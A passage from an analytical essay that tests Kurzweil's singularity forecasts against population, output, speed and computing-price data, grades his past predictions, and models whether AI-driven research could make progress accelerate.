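The case for acceleration is stronger if it drops the straight line and relies on coarse facts. For most of the history of life, microbes were the only living things on Earth. Early humans made much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, while the past two centuries have changed how nearly everyone lives. Gaps in our memory of the past could not plausibly account for a difference that large.

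Even if the line were sound, it would support hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects, because, as Korotayev points out, a straight line on these axes is a hyperbola. The line does not fit a rate of progress that doubles every decade either. At that rate of doubling, progress in 1500 would have been about a quadrillion times slower than in 2000, so a change that took ten years in 2000 would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. Kurzweil does hold that doubling times were longer in the past, but then the ten-year figure depends on the most recent milestones, which vary the most with who makes the list.

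Modis, a sceptic, has used his milestones to argue that change is about to slow down, but his choice of milestones is no more reliable than that of others. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) calculated that an exponential trend would have brought five new milestones between 2009 and 2021. He counted none, and he used an S-curve to predict the next one in 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone, dated it to 2023 and moved the following one to about 2050. By his reckoning, AI came fourteen years later than the exponential trend predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve did. His new list draws partly on 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

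### World population and the doomsday of 2026

Population counts do not depend on anyone's idea of what was important. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date on which the human population would approach infinity if it "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the paper used 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Von Foerster and his colleagues found that the percentage added each year had risen roughly in proportion to the number of people, which makes the growth hyperbolic. If N is population and C a constant, then

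dN/dt = N²/C, and so N = C/(t* − t).

Their best fit put t* at 2026.87 and raised the bracket to the power 0.99. With N in billions, C was 179.

*Time* magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite. The calculation showed that the old pattern had to end within a lifetime. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

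| Year | 1960 formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

World population stayed above the hyperbolic forecast for thirty years. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Yet Korotayev dates the end of the hyperbolic pattern to the early 1970s. Both were right, because Umpleby was comparing the number of people and Korotayev the shape of the curve. Annual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell, whereas under the formula it would have kept rising, to nearly 4 per cent by 2000. Because population had started above the curve, it did not drop below it until the 1990s, decades after the trend had broken.

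On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people, and the number was growing by less than 1 per cent a year. The acceleration ended because people in one country after another chose to have fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more able to control how many they had. It was not caused by a shortage of food or space.

Modis argues that all natural growth follows an S-curve, and he treats population as a model of how every exponential ends. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't show where the curve will level off. In 2006 his fit to twentieth-century data gave a ceiling of 9 billion people. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) fitted the same type of curve to data since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to pause at about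 a third of the population. It kept growing, and about three-quarters of the world's people are now online.

### World output

Economists have a reason to expect growth to accelerate with population. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Michael Kremer built this loop into a model in 1993 and found that population growth had risen with population for most of the past million years. He also used a test that did not depend on guesses about ancient population sizes. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. Larger regions had room for more people, and by 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size.

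If technology raises income per person as well as the number of people, total output should accelerate faster than population. Korotayev describes world output as a quadratic hyperbola, proportional to 1/(t* − t)², where t* is the date at which output would become infinite. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a related model, with random shocks added, to output since 10,000 BCE. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, two years after the date Kurzweil predicted for the singularity.

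The early data are weak evidence, however. Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE or even in the year 1000. Researchers estimate it by multiplying a rough population figure by an assumed income close to subsistence, so the older part of the output record mostly repeats the population record. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson fitted the same kind of data with three separate exponential eras, for hunting, farming and industry. In this model, growth jumps at two transitions and need not accelerate between them. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the ancient figures are too unreliable to support the smooth hyperbola over a few abrupt changes of this kind. The choice affects the forecast because a hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, while two past jumps provide very little basis for predicting when a third will come.

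The blogger Scott Alexander also selected among data points when he charted the shrinking doubling time of the world economy in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why he had left out points near the year 0 and in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, along with periods when output fell. Alexander answered that his version made more sense to him, and linked to a fuller graph that he said showed the same pattern.

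The figures since 1960 are much more reliable, and they show no acceleration. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3 per cent a year recently. A quadratic hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047 would require growth of nearly 10 per cent in 2026. The most likely explanation is that Kremer's loop stopped working when rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children. AI that could do research might restart the loop by adding researchers without more births, so the future of the trend could depend on AI.

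### The human speed record

The record of the fastest speed at which people have travelled doesn't rely on guesses about ancient events, and it leaves little room to choose which events to include. For thousands of years the limit was a galloping horse. Trains passed it in the nineteenth century, and in 1903 an experimental electric railcar in Germany reached 210 kilometres per hour. Aircraft broke the sound barrier in 1947. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961 at about 28,000 kilometres per hour, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,897 kilometres per hour on their way back from the Moon in May 1969.

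Between 1903 and 1969, the human speed record doubled about every nine years. Each technique took over from one that was nearing its limit, just as Kurzweil describes for computing. Extending the trend from 1969 would have put people at about 3.5 million kilometres per hour by 2025, but no crew beat Apollo 10 in the half-century after its flight. Spacecraft falling back to Earth from the Moon arrive at close to escape velocity because Earth's gravity sets their speed. The capsules of NASA's Artemis programme return from the Moon in the same way, so they could change the record only slightly.

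Engineers planned a successor to chemical rockets. The United States tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s but cancelled the programme in 1973. Nobody had an urgent reason to send people anywhere faster, so the demand that was supposed to bring in the next technique was missing. If Kurzweil sets spacecraft aside because they are not an information technology, he cannot count the steam engine or upright walking as evidence for his law.

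Population, output and speed all accelerated over long periods, but all three stopped accelerating within about a decade of 1970. The historical record does not show that acceleration must continue.

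## Computing power and Kurzweil's other forecasts compared with what happened

Computing kept improving long after population, output and speed had slowed, so it is Kurzweil's best evidence. It is also the field where he gave a formula that anyone can check against prices. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) wrote that the amount of computing a dollar buys had shown "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth" for 110 years.

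### What $1,000 buys

The formula Kurzweil fitted in 2001 gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and 10^24.4 in 2045. The time this figure takes to double shrinks from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and ten and a half months now. He put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023.

The best recent measurements come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. For each quarter since 2023, its researchers added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 "bit-operations" per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend shows performance per dollar growing 49 per cent a year, which doubles it every 1.7 years.

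The number of bit-operations is the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers the chip is working on. The multiplication is needed because chips can trade precision for speed. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits. Neural networks work well with much less precision, so chipmakers have moved to 16, 8 and even 4 bits, and each halving lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32 bits throughout to make old and new chips comparable, which leaves out much of what AI developers have gained. Counting each chip in its fastest format overstates progress, because part of the apparent gain comes from using less precise numbers.

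We have to divide Epoch's figure by a number of bits to compare it with the formula. For the end of 2025, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000.

| Number format | Operations per second for $1,000, end of 2025 | Shortfall against the formula | When the formula reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^13 | about 1,260 times | 2016 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^14 | about 630 times | 2017 |
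| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | about 315 times | 2018 |

Kurzweil also changed the kind of calculation he was counting. His figures from 2000 onwards assume "neural net" calculations, the simple sums that combine signals across connections. He thought suitable hardware would do these at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary calculations. AI chips are that hardware, since they do little except multiply and add short numbers, so the measured prices already include any discount. The forecast should therefore not be divided by 100 to allow for it, which would cut the 8-bit shortfall to about six.

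Smaller adjustments would narrow or widen the gap. Adjusting for inflation almost halves it, since $1,000 in 2000 is worth nearly $1,900 in 2025 money. Two other differences would widen it. Epoch's prices cover only the chip on its card, while Kurzweil's $1,000 bought a whole computer, and the speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach. Nvidia's large profit margin accounts for some of the gap by raising the average price, but even Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch prices at roughly what Google pays its suppliers, falls short of the formula by a factor of about 245.

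So on the 8-bit measure, the computing power that Kurzweil equated with a brain cost about $114,000 at the end of 2025. At the current rate of improvement it will cost $1,000 around 2038, fifteen years after his date. (Whether that much computing would be enough to run an emulation is another matter.)

### Exponential growth without the acceleration

When Kurzweil published the formula, other people's data supported him. The computer scientist Jim Gray also multiplied operations by bits and divided by price in his 1999 lecture *What Next?*. He found that the result doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

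In the most careful later test, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six series covering the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Using only the record-breaking machines, they could reject plain exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, for all six series because the doubling times had shrunk.

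They could not say which faster curve was right. They tried a double exponential, a hyperbola and a pair of exponentials joined at a break. All three fitted the past about equally well, but their projections differed greatly. On their preferred score, which penalises extra parameters, the double exponential came third, though the scores were close. The joined exponentials scored best in five of the six series. They imply that growth sped up once, perhaps around the Second World War, and then held a steady rate, with no continuing acceleration.

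Chips sold since then fit the steady pace better. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, so it provides 37 times as much computing power for the same money. That is an improvement of 49 per cent a year over nine years, the same rate as in the quarterly figures since 2023. Kurzweil's formula predicted an improvement of about 800 times over the same period.

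Computing per dollar is growing exponentially, but more slowly than in the 1990s. Its doubling time has lengthened from one year to 1.7 years, whereas double exponential growth would require it to shorten. The comparison is rough because Gray priced whole systems and Epoch prices chips.

Shorter periods could support almost any conclusion. Value for money rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) offers a useful model of such variation. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock that later years do not undo. Because the shocks accumulate, a forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches, even when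 the forecaster knows the average rate perfectly. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened, and the errors grew about as the model predicted.

The date when $1,000 will buy 10^19 operations per second depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Kurzweil's formula requires 6 × 3.4^(x/100) − 11 = 19, where x is the number of years since 1900. This gives 3.4^(x/100) = 5 and x = 131.5, the middle of 2031. The measured level at the end of 2025 was 1.75 × 10^14, so reaching 10^19 requires an improvement by a factor of about 57,000, or 15.8 doublings. At 1.7 years each, they would take 27 years, until about 2053. Epoch's range of uncertainty for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, gives dates from 2048 to 2062. Even if growth immediately returned to the rates in the formula, starting from the measured level, $1,000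 would not buy 10^19 until about 2039.

By 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, the gap would be far wider. With growth of 49 per cent a year, $1,000 would then buy about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly one seven-millionth of the formula's figure.

A supporter of Kurzweil has a strong reply, which is that computing operations matter only for what they accomplish. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running language models on standard tests and found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 every year. That is much faster than the improvement in Kurzweil's formula, which is now a factor of 2.2 a year. The difference comes largely from better software and smaller models that do the work of bigger ones. This is impressive evidence of progress in AI, but it supports uploading less, because replacing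 a large language model with a small one does not reduce the number of neurons in the brain to be simulated.

### What came after the shrinking transistor

Shrinking transistors met a limit well before 2019, the latest date Kurzweil gave for the end of Moore's law. Around 2005, engineers found that they could no longer run smaller transistors much faster without overheating the chip, so they put more processors side by side. Graphics chips, designed to compute thousands of pixels at once, turned out to suit neural networks very well and became the main hardware for AI.

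Carbon nanotubes, one of Kurzweil's candidates to replace silicon chips, did not come close to doing so. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, predicted that three-dimensional nanotube lattices would be in widespread use by 2019. That year, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, while the largest silicon chips had tens of billions.

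Kurzweil's forecast of three-dimensional chips was more accurate. In 2010 he pointed to a Samsung memory module whose chips were stacked and wired together through holes in the silicon, and he expected the technique to reach the memory market in 2012. AI chips now depend on memory stacked this way, which sits in the same package as the processor and supplies it with data. The processors are still mostly flat, partly because heat is hard to remove from the middle of a stack. All of these chips are made of silicon, so engineers have extended the fifth paradigm, not replaced it with a sixth.

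For decades each generation of chips made transistors cheaper, but this benefit of Moore's law has faded. In 2023 the Google engineer Milind Shah presented figures in which the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2012. In other estimates the cost has kept falling, but slowly. Much of the recent improvement has come from designing chips for one kind of arithmetic, and some of those gains can't be repeated. For example, a chip design that has gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit numbers can halve their length only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

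Prices can also rise. In 2026 AI data centres bought so much memory that it became scarce, and phones and personal computers became more expensive. Kurzweil's second feedback loop does not account for this. When spending grows faster than factories can expand, it just raises prices in the short run.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The computing power available to AI has grown much faster than 49 per cent a year, mostly because buyers have spent more. People sometimes cite this growth as proof of the law of accelerating returns. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the performance each dollar bought rose 2.5 times, so the computing power sold rose fortyfold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, three-quarters of that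 growth came from larger budgets and a quarter from more performance per dollar.

How much of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending and how much from better chips varies from year to year. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, spending rose by 56 per cent and computing power per unit of spending by about 80 per cent, so better chips accounted for more than half of the growth.

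The largest training runs depend even more on money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year.

Spending on AI chips cannot keep growing this fast for long. Buyers now spend about $240 billion a year on them. If that sum kept growing by 56 per cent annually, it would equal today's world output in about fourteen years. Growth already seems to be slowing. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024.

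The boom also tests Kurzweil's equations, in which computing per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to spending on computation. A sixteenfold rise in spending should therefore eventually make progress many times faster. So far the growth rate is 49 per cent, the same as before the boom. The effect may still appear, because AI chips are only part of all spending on computers and a new chip takes several years to design.

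Spending may also lower costs by increasing production. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared this with a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. Across 62 technologies, Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, because the two laws are equivalent when costs fall and production grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law.

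Once production stops growing exponentially, the generalised Moore's law predicts that prices will keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that they will fall more slowly, because a factory with constant output takes longer and longer to double its cumulative total. If Wright was right, part of the 49 per cent is a result of rising sales, and the figure will shrink when the boom ends. The historical data cannot show which law is right because production was growing for almost every technology in the sample.

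The same work weakens Kurzweil's claim that information technologies obey a law of their own. In 2010 he responded to jokes about razors with ever more blades by saying that shavers were "not (yet) an information technology". Nagy and colleagues found that the costs of beer production and offshore gas pipelines also fall exponentially, but more slowly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews a series of studies which agree that, over the long term, individual technologies improve at roughly constant yearly rates, and that these rates differ a great deal. Some technologies hardly improve at all. Farmer and Lafond note that solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while coal prices show no long-term trend over 150 years and American nuclear power became two or three times more expensive. Calling brain scanning an information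 technology is therefore little help in predicting how fast it will improve, and its rate of improvement has to be measured.

### Five scores for one forecaster

Kurzweil has made hundreds of other dated predictions, and he grades himself generously. Of 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were only a few years off. Together these make up 86 per cent of the total. He called 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

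Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and iPods worn as pins as examples. To support his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, he counted cameras and music players as computers. Some of his wording is also hard to grade fairly, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argued. In 2005, for example, he wrote that by the end of the decade "computers will disappear as distinct physical objects", and a smartphone could count for or against that prediction.

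In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013), a researcher who studies predictions about AI, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave harsher ratings, with 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong thought this was a respectable record for such specific forecasts, but that Kurzweil had assessed his own accuracy very poorly.

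In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The programmer Dan Luu applied an even stricter standard to a list of predictions from Wikipedia, which Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. Luu read each prediction literally, required both claims to be true if a prediction joined two with "and", and counted 4 of the 59 as correct.

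| Grader | Forecasts | Counted as right | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | A few years late still counts |
| Armstrong's first group | 172 for 2009 | 42% | True or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | The same 172 | 30% | True or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 2019 group | 105 for 2019 | 24% | True or weakly true |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | Literally true by the date |

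None of these percentages measures foresight very well, because easy predictions count as much as hard ones. The prediction for 2019 that Armstrong's volunteers rated most accurate, for example, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. One volunteer cited Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer had to mark the first half false and the second true, so a failed forecast scored 50 per cent.

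Still, the trend between the two dates is informative because Armstrong used the same scale for both. The ten-year forecasts did clearly better than the twenty-year ones. If a forecaster expects double-exponential growth and actual growth is exponential or slower, the errors should increase over time in this way.

### Information and bodies

One reader commented on Armstrong's post that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. The 2019 ratings are consistent with this. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. All five concerned virtual reality, either telephone calls with projected three-dimensional images or artificial touch so convincing that people would often prefer it to real touch.

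The table takes ten of his forecasts for 2019, the first five about information and the rest about bodies, materials and machines.

| Forecast for 2019 | In 2019 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People routinely use machine translation in conversation | Partly | Yes |
| Neural networks are in wide use | Yes | Yes |
| Computers make art and music in every field | Experiments only | Yes |
| People begin to have deep relationships with automated personalities | Rarely | Yes |
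| Paper books are almost obsolete | No | No |
| Nanotubes are the main material of computing | No | No |
| Manufacturers begin to use nanoengineered machines | No | No |
| People with spinal injuries walk and climb steps with nerve stimulation and robotic supports | A few, in trials | Still few |
| Reliable household robots are everywhere | Mostly vacuum cleaners | Mostly vacuum cleaners |
| Computers do most of the driving | No | Robotaxis in some cities |

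These forecasts are a selection, not a random sample. Several of the information forecasts were right but a few years early. Most of the physical ones have not begun to come true, including Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year.

A likely reason is that a developer can improve a program and send it to a billion people the same week, while a new implant needs surgery, trials and years of monitoring patients, and a new material needs factories. Even an information technology spreads only if people want it, as the paper books show. Uploading would need progress in both information technology and physical technologies such as implants and materials, and Kurzweil's record is a reason for confidence only about information technology.

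### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's most famous prediction looks on track. He has said since 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 on it. Under the rules of the bet, three judges each interview the machine and three people, for two hours each. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran an easier version with five-minute conversations. Judges who talked to both a person and the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time.

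AI has improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. To pass as human in Kapor's test, a program would now have to hide how much it knows. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level conversation looks safe, and the true date is quite possibly earlier.

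Kurzweil deserves credit for this, since few people in 1999 would have put the date so early. But he was right about AI even though he was wrong about the price of computing by a factor of hundreds, so the AI forecast cannot have depended on that price. Companies made up the difference by spending more. They can afford to because they train a model once and spread the cost across millions of customers, and each copy computes only while it is answering someone. An uploaded person would need their own computer running all the time, so the price of each operation would matter much more to them.

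## Whether AI makes research speed itself up

Kurzweil's third premise requires AI to take over research and speed it up, and that research to produce better AI, which speeds research up further. AI could converse well, and even become very good at research, without this happening, for example if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

### Good's argument and its crucial step

Good's argument depends on a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Chalmers reasons that since people designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and so can every machine after it.

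Chalmers also set the argument out as three premises. The first is that people will build AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a human. The second is that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. All three apply only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

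Getting from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can improve to get better results. Engineers who reach human level by training programs can go on to train better ones. Reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine it to produce a superhuman child. Brain emulation may be closer to reproduction, since copying a brain faithfully doesn't show engineers how to build a better one, though they might run the copy faster.

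Getting from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can make a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on without limit. Chalmers suspected that the gains would be larger, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He contrasted Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with the average person, who has designed nothing comparable.

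One genius is weak evidence for a law about all possible minds, and Chalmers himself lists ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or might have little to do with skill at design. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations followed.

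The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes to build. If each one takes a year and is 10 per cent better than the last, intelligence grows by 10 per cent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some other input to research runs short.

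### A growth model with a threshold

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model that sets the efforts of researchers against the rising difficulty of their work. Let A be the level of a technology and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β),

where c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth that a given amount of effort produces.

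If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. If the number of researchers grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as R, where λ/β is the return to research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and better AI does more of it, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes c·A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The table starts A at 1 and uses c = 0.05 a year and λ = 1, so growth begins at 5 per cent a year in every column.

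| Years | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 1,600 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| 40 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |

For the first ten years the columns are almost indistinguishable. Anyone watching such a process would find it hard to tell early on whether it was going to explode or fizzle out. (The infinity itself comes from treating feedback as instantaneous, as Ord pointed out, so the thing to watch for is a rising growth rate.)

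In this model, the exponents determine whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Speed doesn't affect that outcome, although a rocket can escape by going fast enough. Doubling c brings the date forward from year 40 to year 20 when β is 0.5, but when β is 1.5, growth still slows down. The exponents play a role like that of the rate at which gravity weakens with distance, which must be fast enough for escape from the Earth to be possible.

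When people and AI share the work, the threshold is more like an escape velocity. Suppose R is a fixed human contribution plus an AI contribution proportional to A. Growth speeds up once AI's share of the research effort exceeds β/λ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that happens when AI does more than half the effective work. Until then growth slows, even though the AI keeps improving. With β = 1.5, AI would have to do more than 150 per cent of the work, so growth never speeds up.

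### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which compares the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind them. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. For the American economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to hold growth steady.

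In the growth model, the 18-fold increase in research effort on chips is evidence for an intelligence explosion, although sceptics often cite it as evidence against one. A doubling every two years is continuous growth of 35 per cent a year, while an 18-fold rise over 43 years is only 6.7 per cent a year. The return to research on chips was therefore about 5, which means β was about 0.2 if λ is 1. For the whole economy, research effort grew at 5.3 per cent a year to sustain growth in income per person of about 2 per cent, which gives a return below 0.4 and a β of about 2.7.

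So chips were far above the threshold, while the economy was far below it. Chip progress still did not explode, because R did not rise with A, which was the other condition. A chip with twice as many transistors could not do the work of twice as many engineers. Programs that do engineers' work might make R rise with A, at least for the design parts of chipmaking.

### Walsh's and Thorstad's objections

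The AI researcher Toby Walsh collected several objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not play chess. He also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Finally, he points out that a machine could improve itself forever and still gain little, because if each improvement is half the size of the one before, they add up to no more than twice the first.

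The halving series is possible, but it assumes a ceiling. In the growth model, ideas can get harder to find even if progress has no ceiling. With β = 1.5, for example, A eventually passes any level, though more and more slowly. Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it is more useful because experimenters can test it. AI research is itself a task, so they can measure how well AI does it.

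The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the hypothesis needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. Besides the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, he cites the risk of bottlenecks, the limits of physics, and hardware's poor record in producing intelligence. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad thinks they plainly have not.

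It is hard to know what would count as 33 million times more intelligent. Chess ratings had the same problem, because a straight line in one unit was an exponential in another. But suppose Thorstad is right that intelligence lags behind hardware. If the research that AI can do grows only as the square root of the number of transistors, a return of 5 falls to 2.5, which is still above the threshold. If it grows as the logarithm, each doubling of transistors adds proportionally less research, and the loop eventually fails. Thorstad's objection is decisive only in the second case, and we can't tell from the transistor count which case holds.

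His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Anyone who argues for an intelligence explosion needs an estimate of the returns for the technology in question, which today is AI software.

### Returns to research on AI software

Software suits a fast feedback loop because programmers can copy an improvement at once, without building a factory. Researchers measure progress in AI software as algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

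Estimates of the return to software research are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. A 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well recorded. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

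Cunningham and colleagues calculate a return of exactly 1 from rough figures, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year. They then add a step missing from the simple model, in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI raises research effort by an amount that has to be measured. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself without more staff or chips, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

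Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point a model scores raises engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because they think the engineers were very likely exaggerating. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

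This result, however, is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. The tripling is an estimate from 2024 that covers only the first and largest stage of training. A later estimate in the same survey of evidence covers every stage and has efficiency rising tenfold a year. If that figure is used and everything else in the formula stays the same, the return becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. That is below the 9 per cent attributed to current models, so the formula would put AI past escape velocity rather than short of it.

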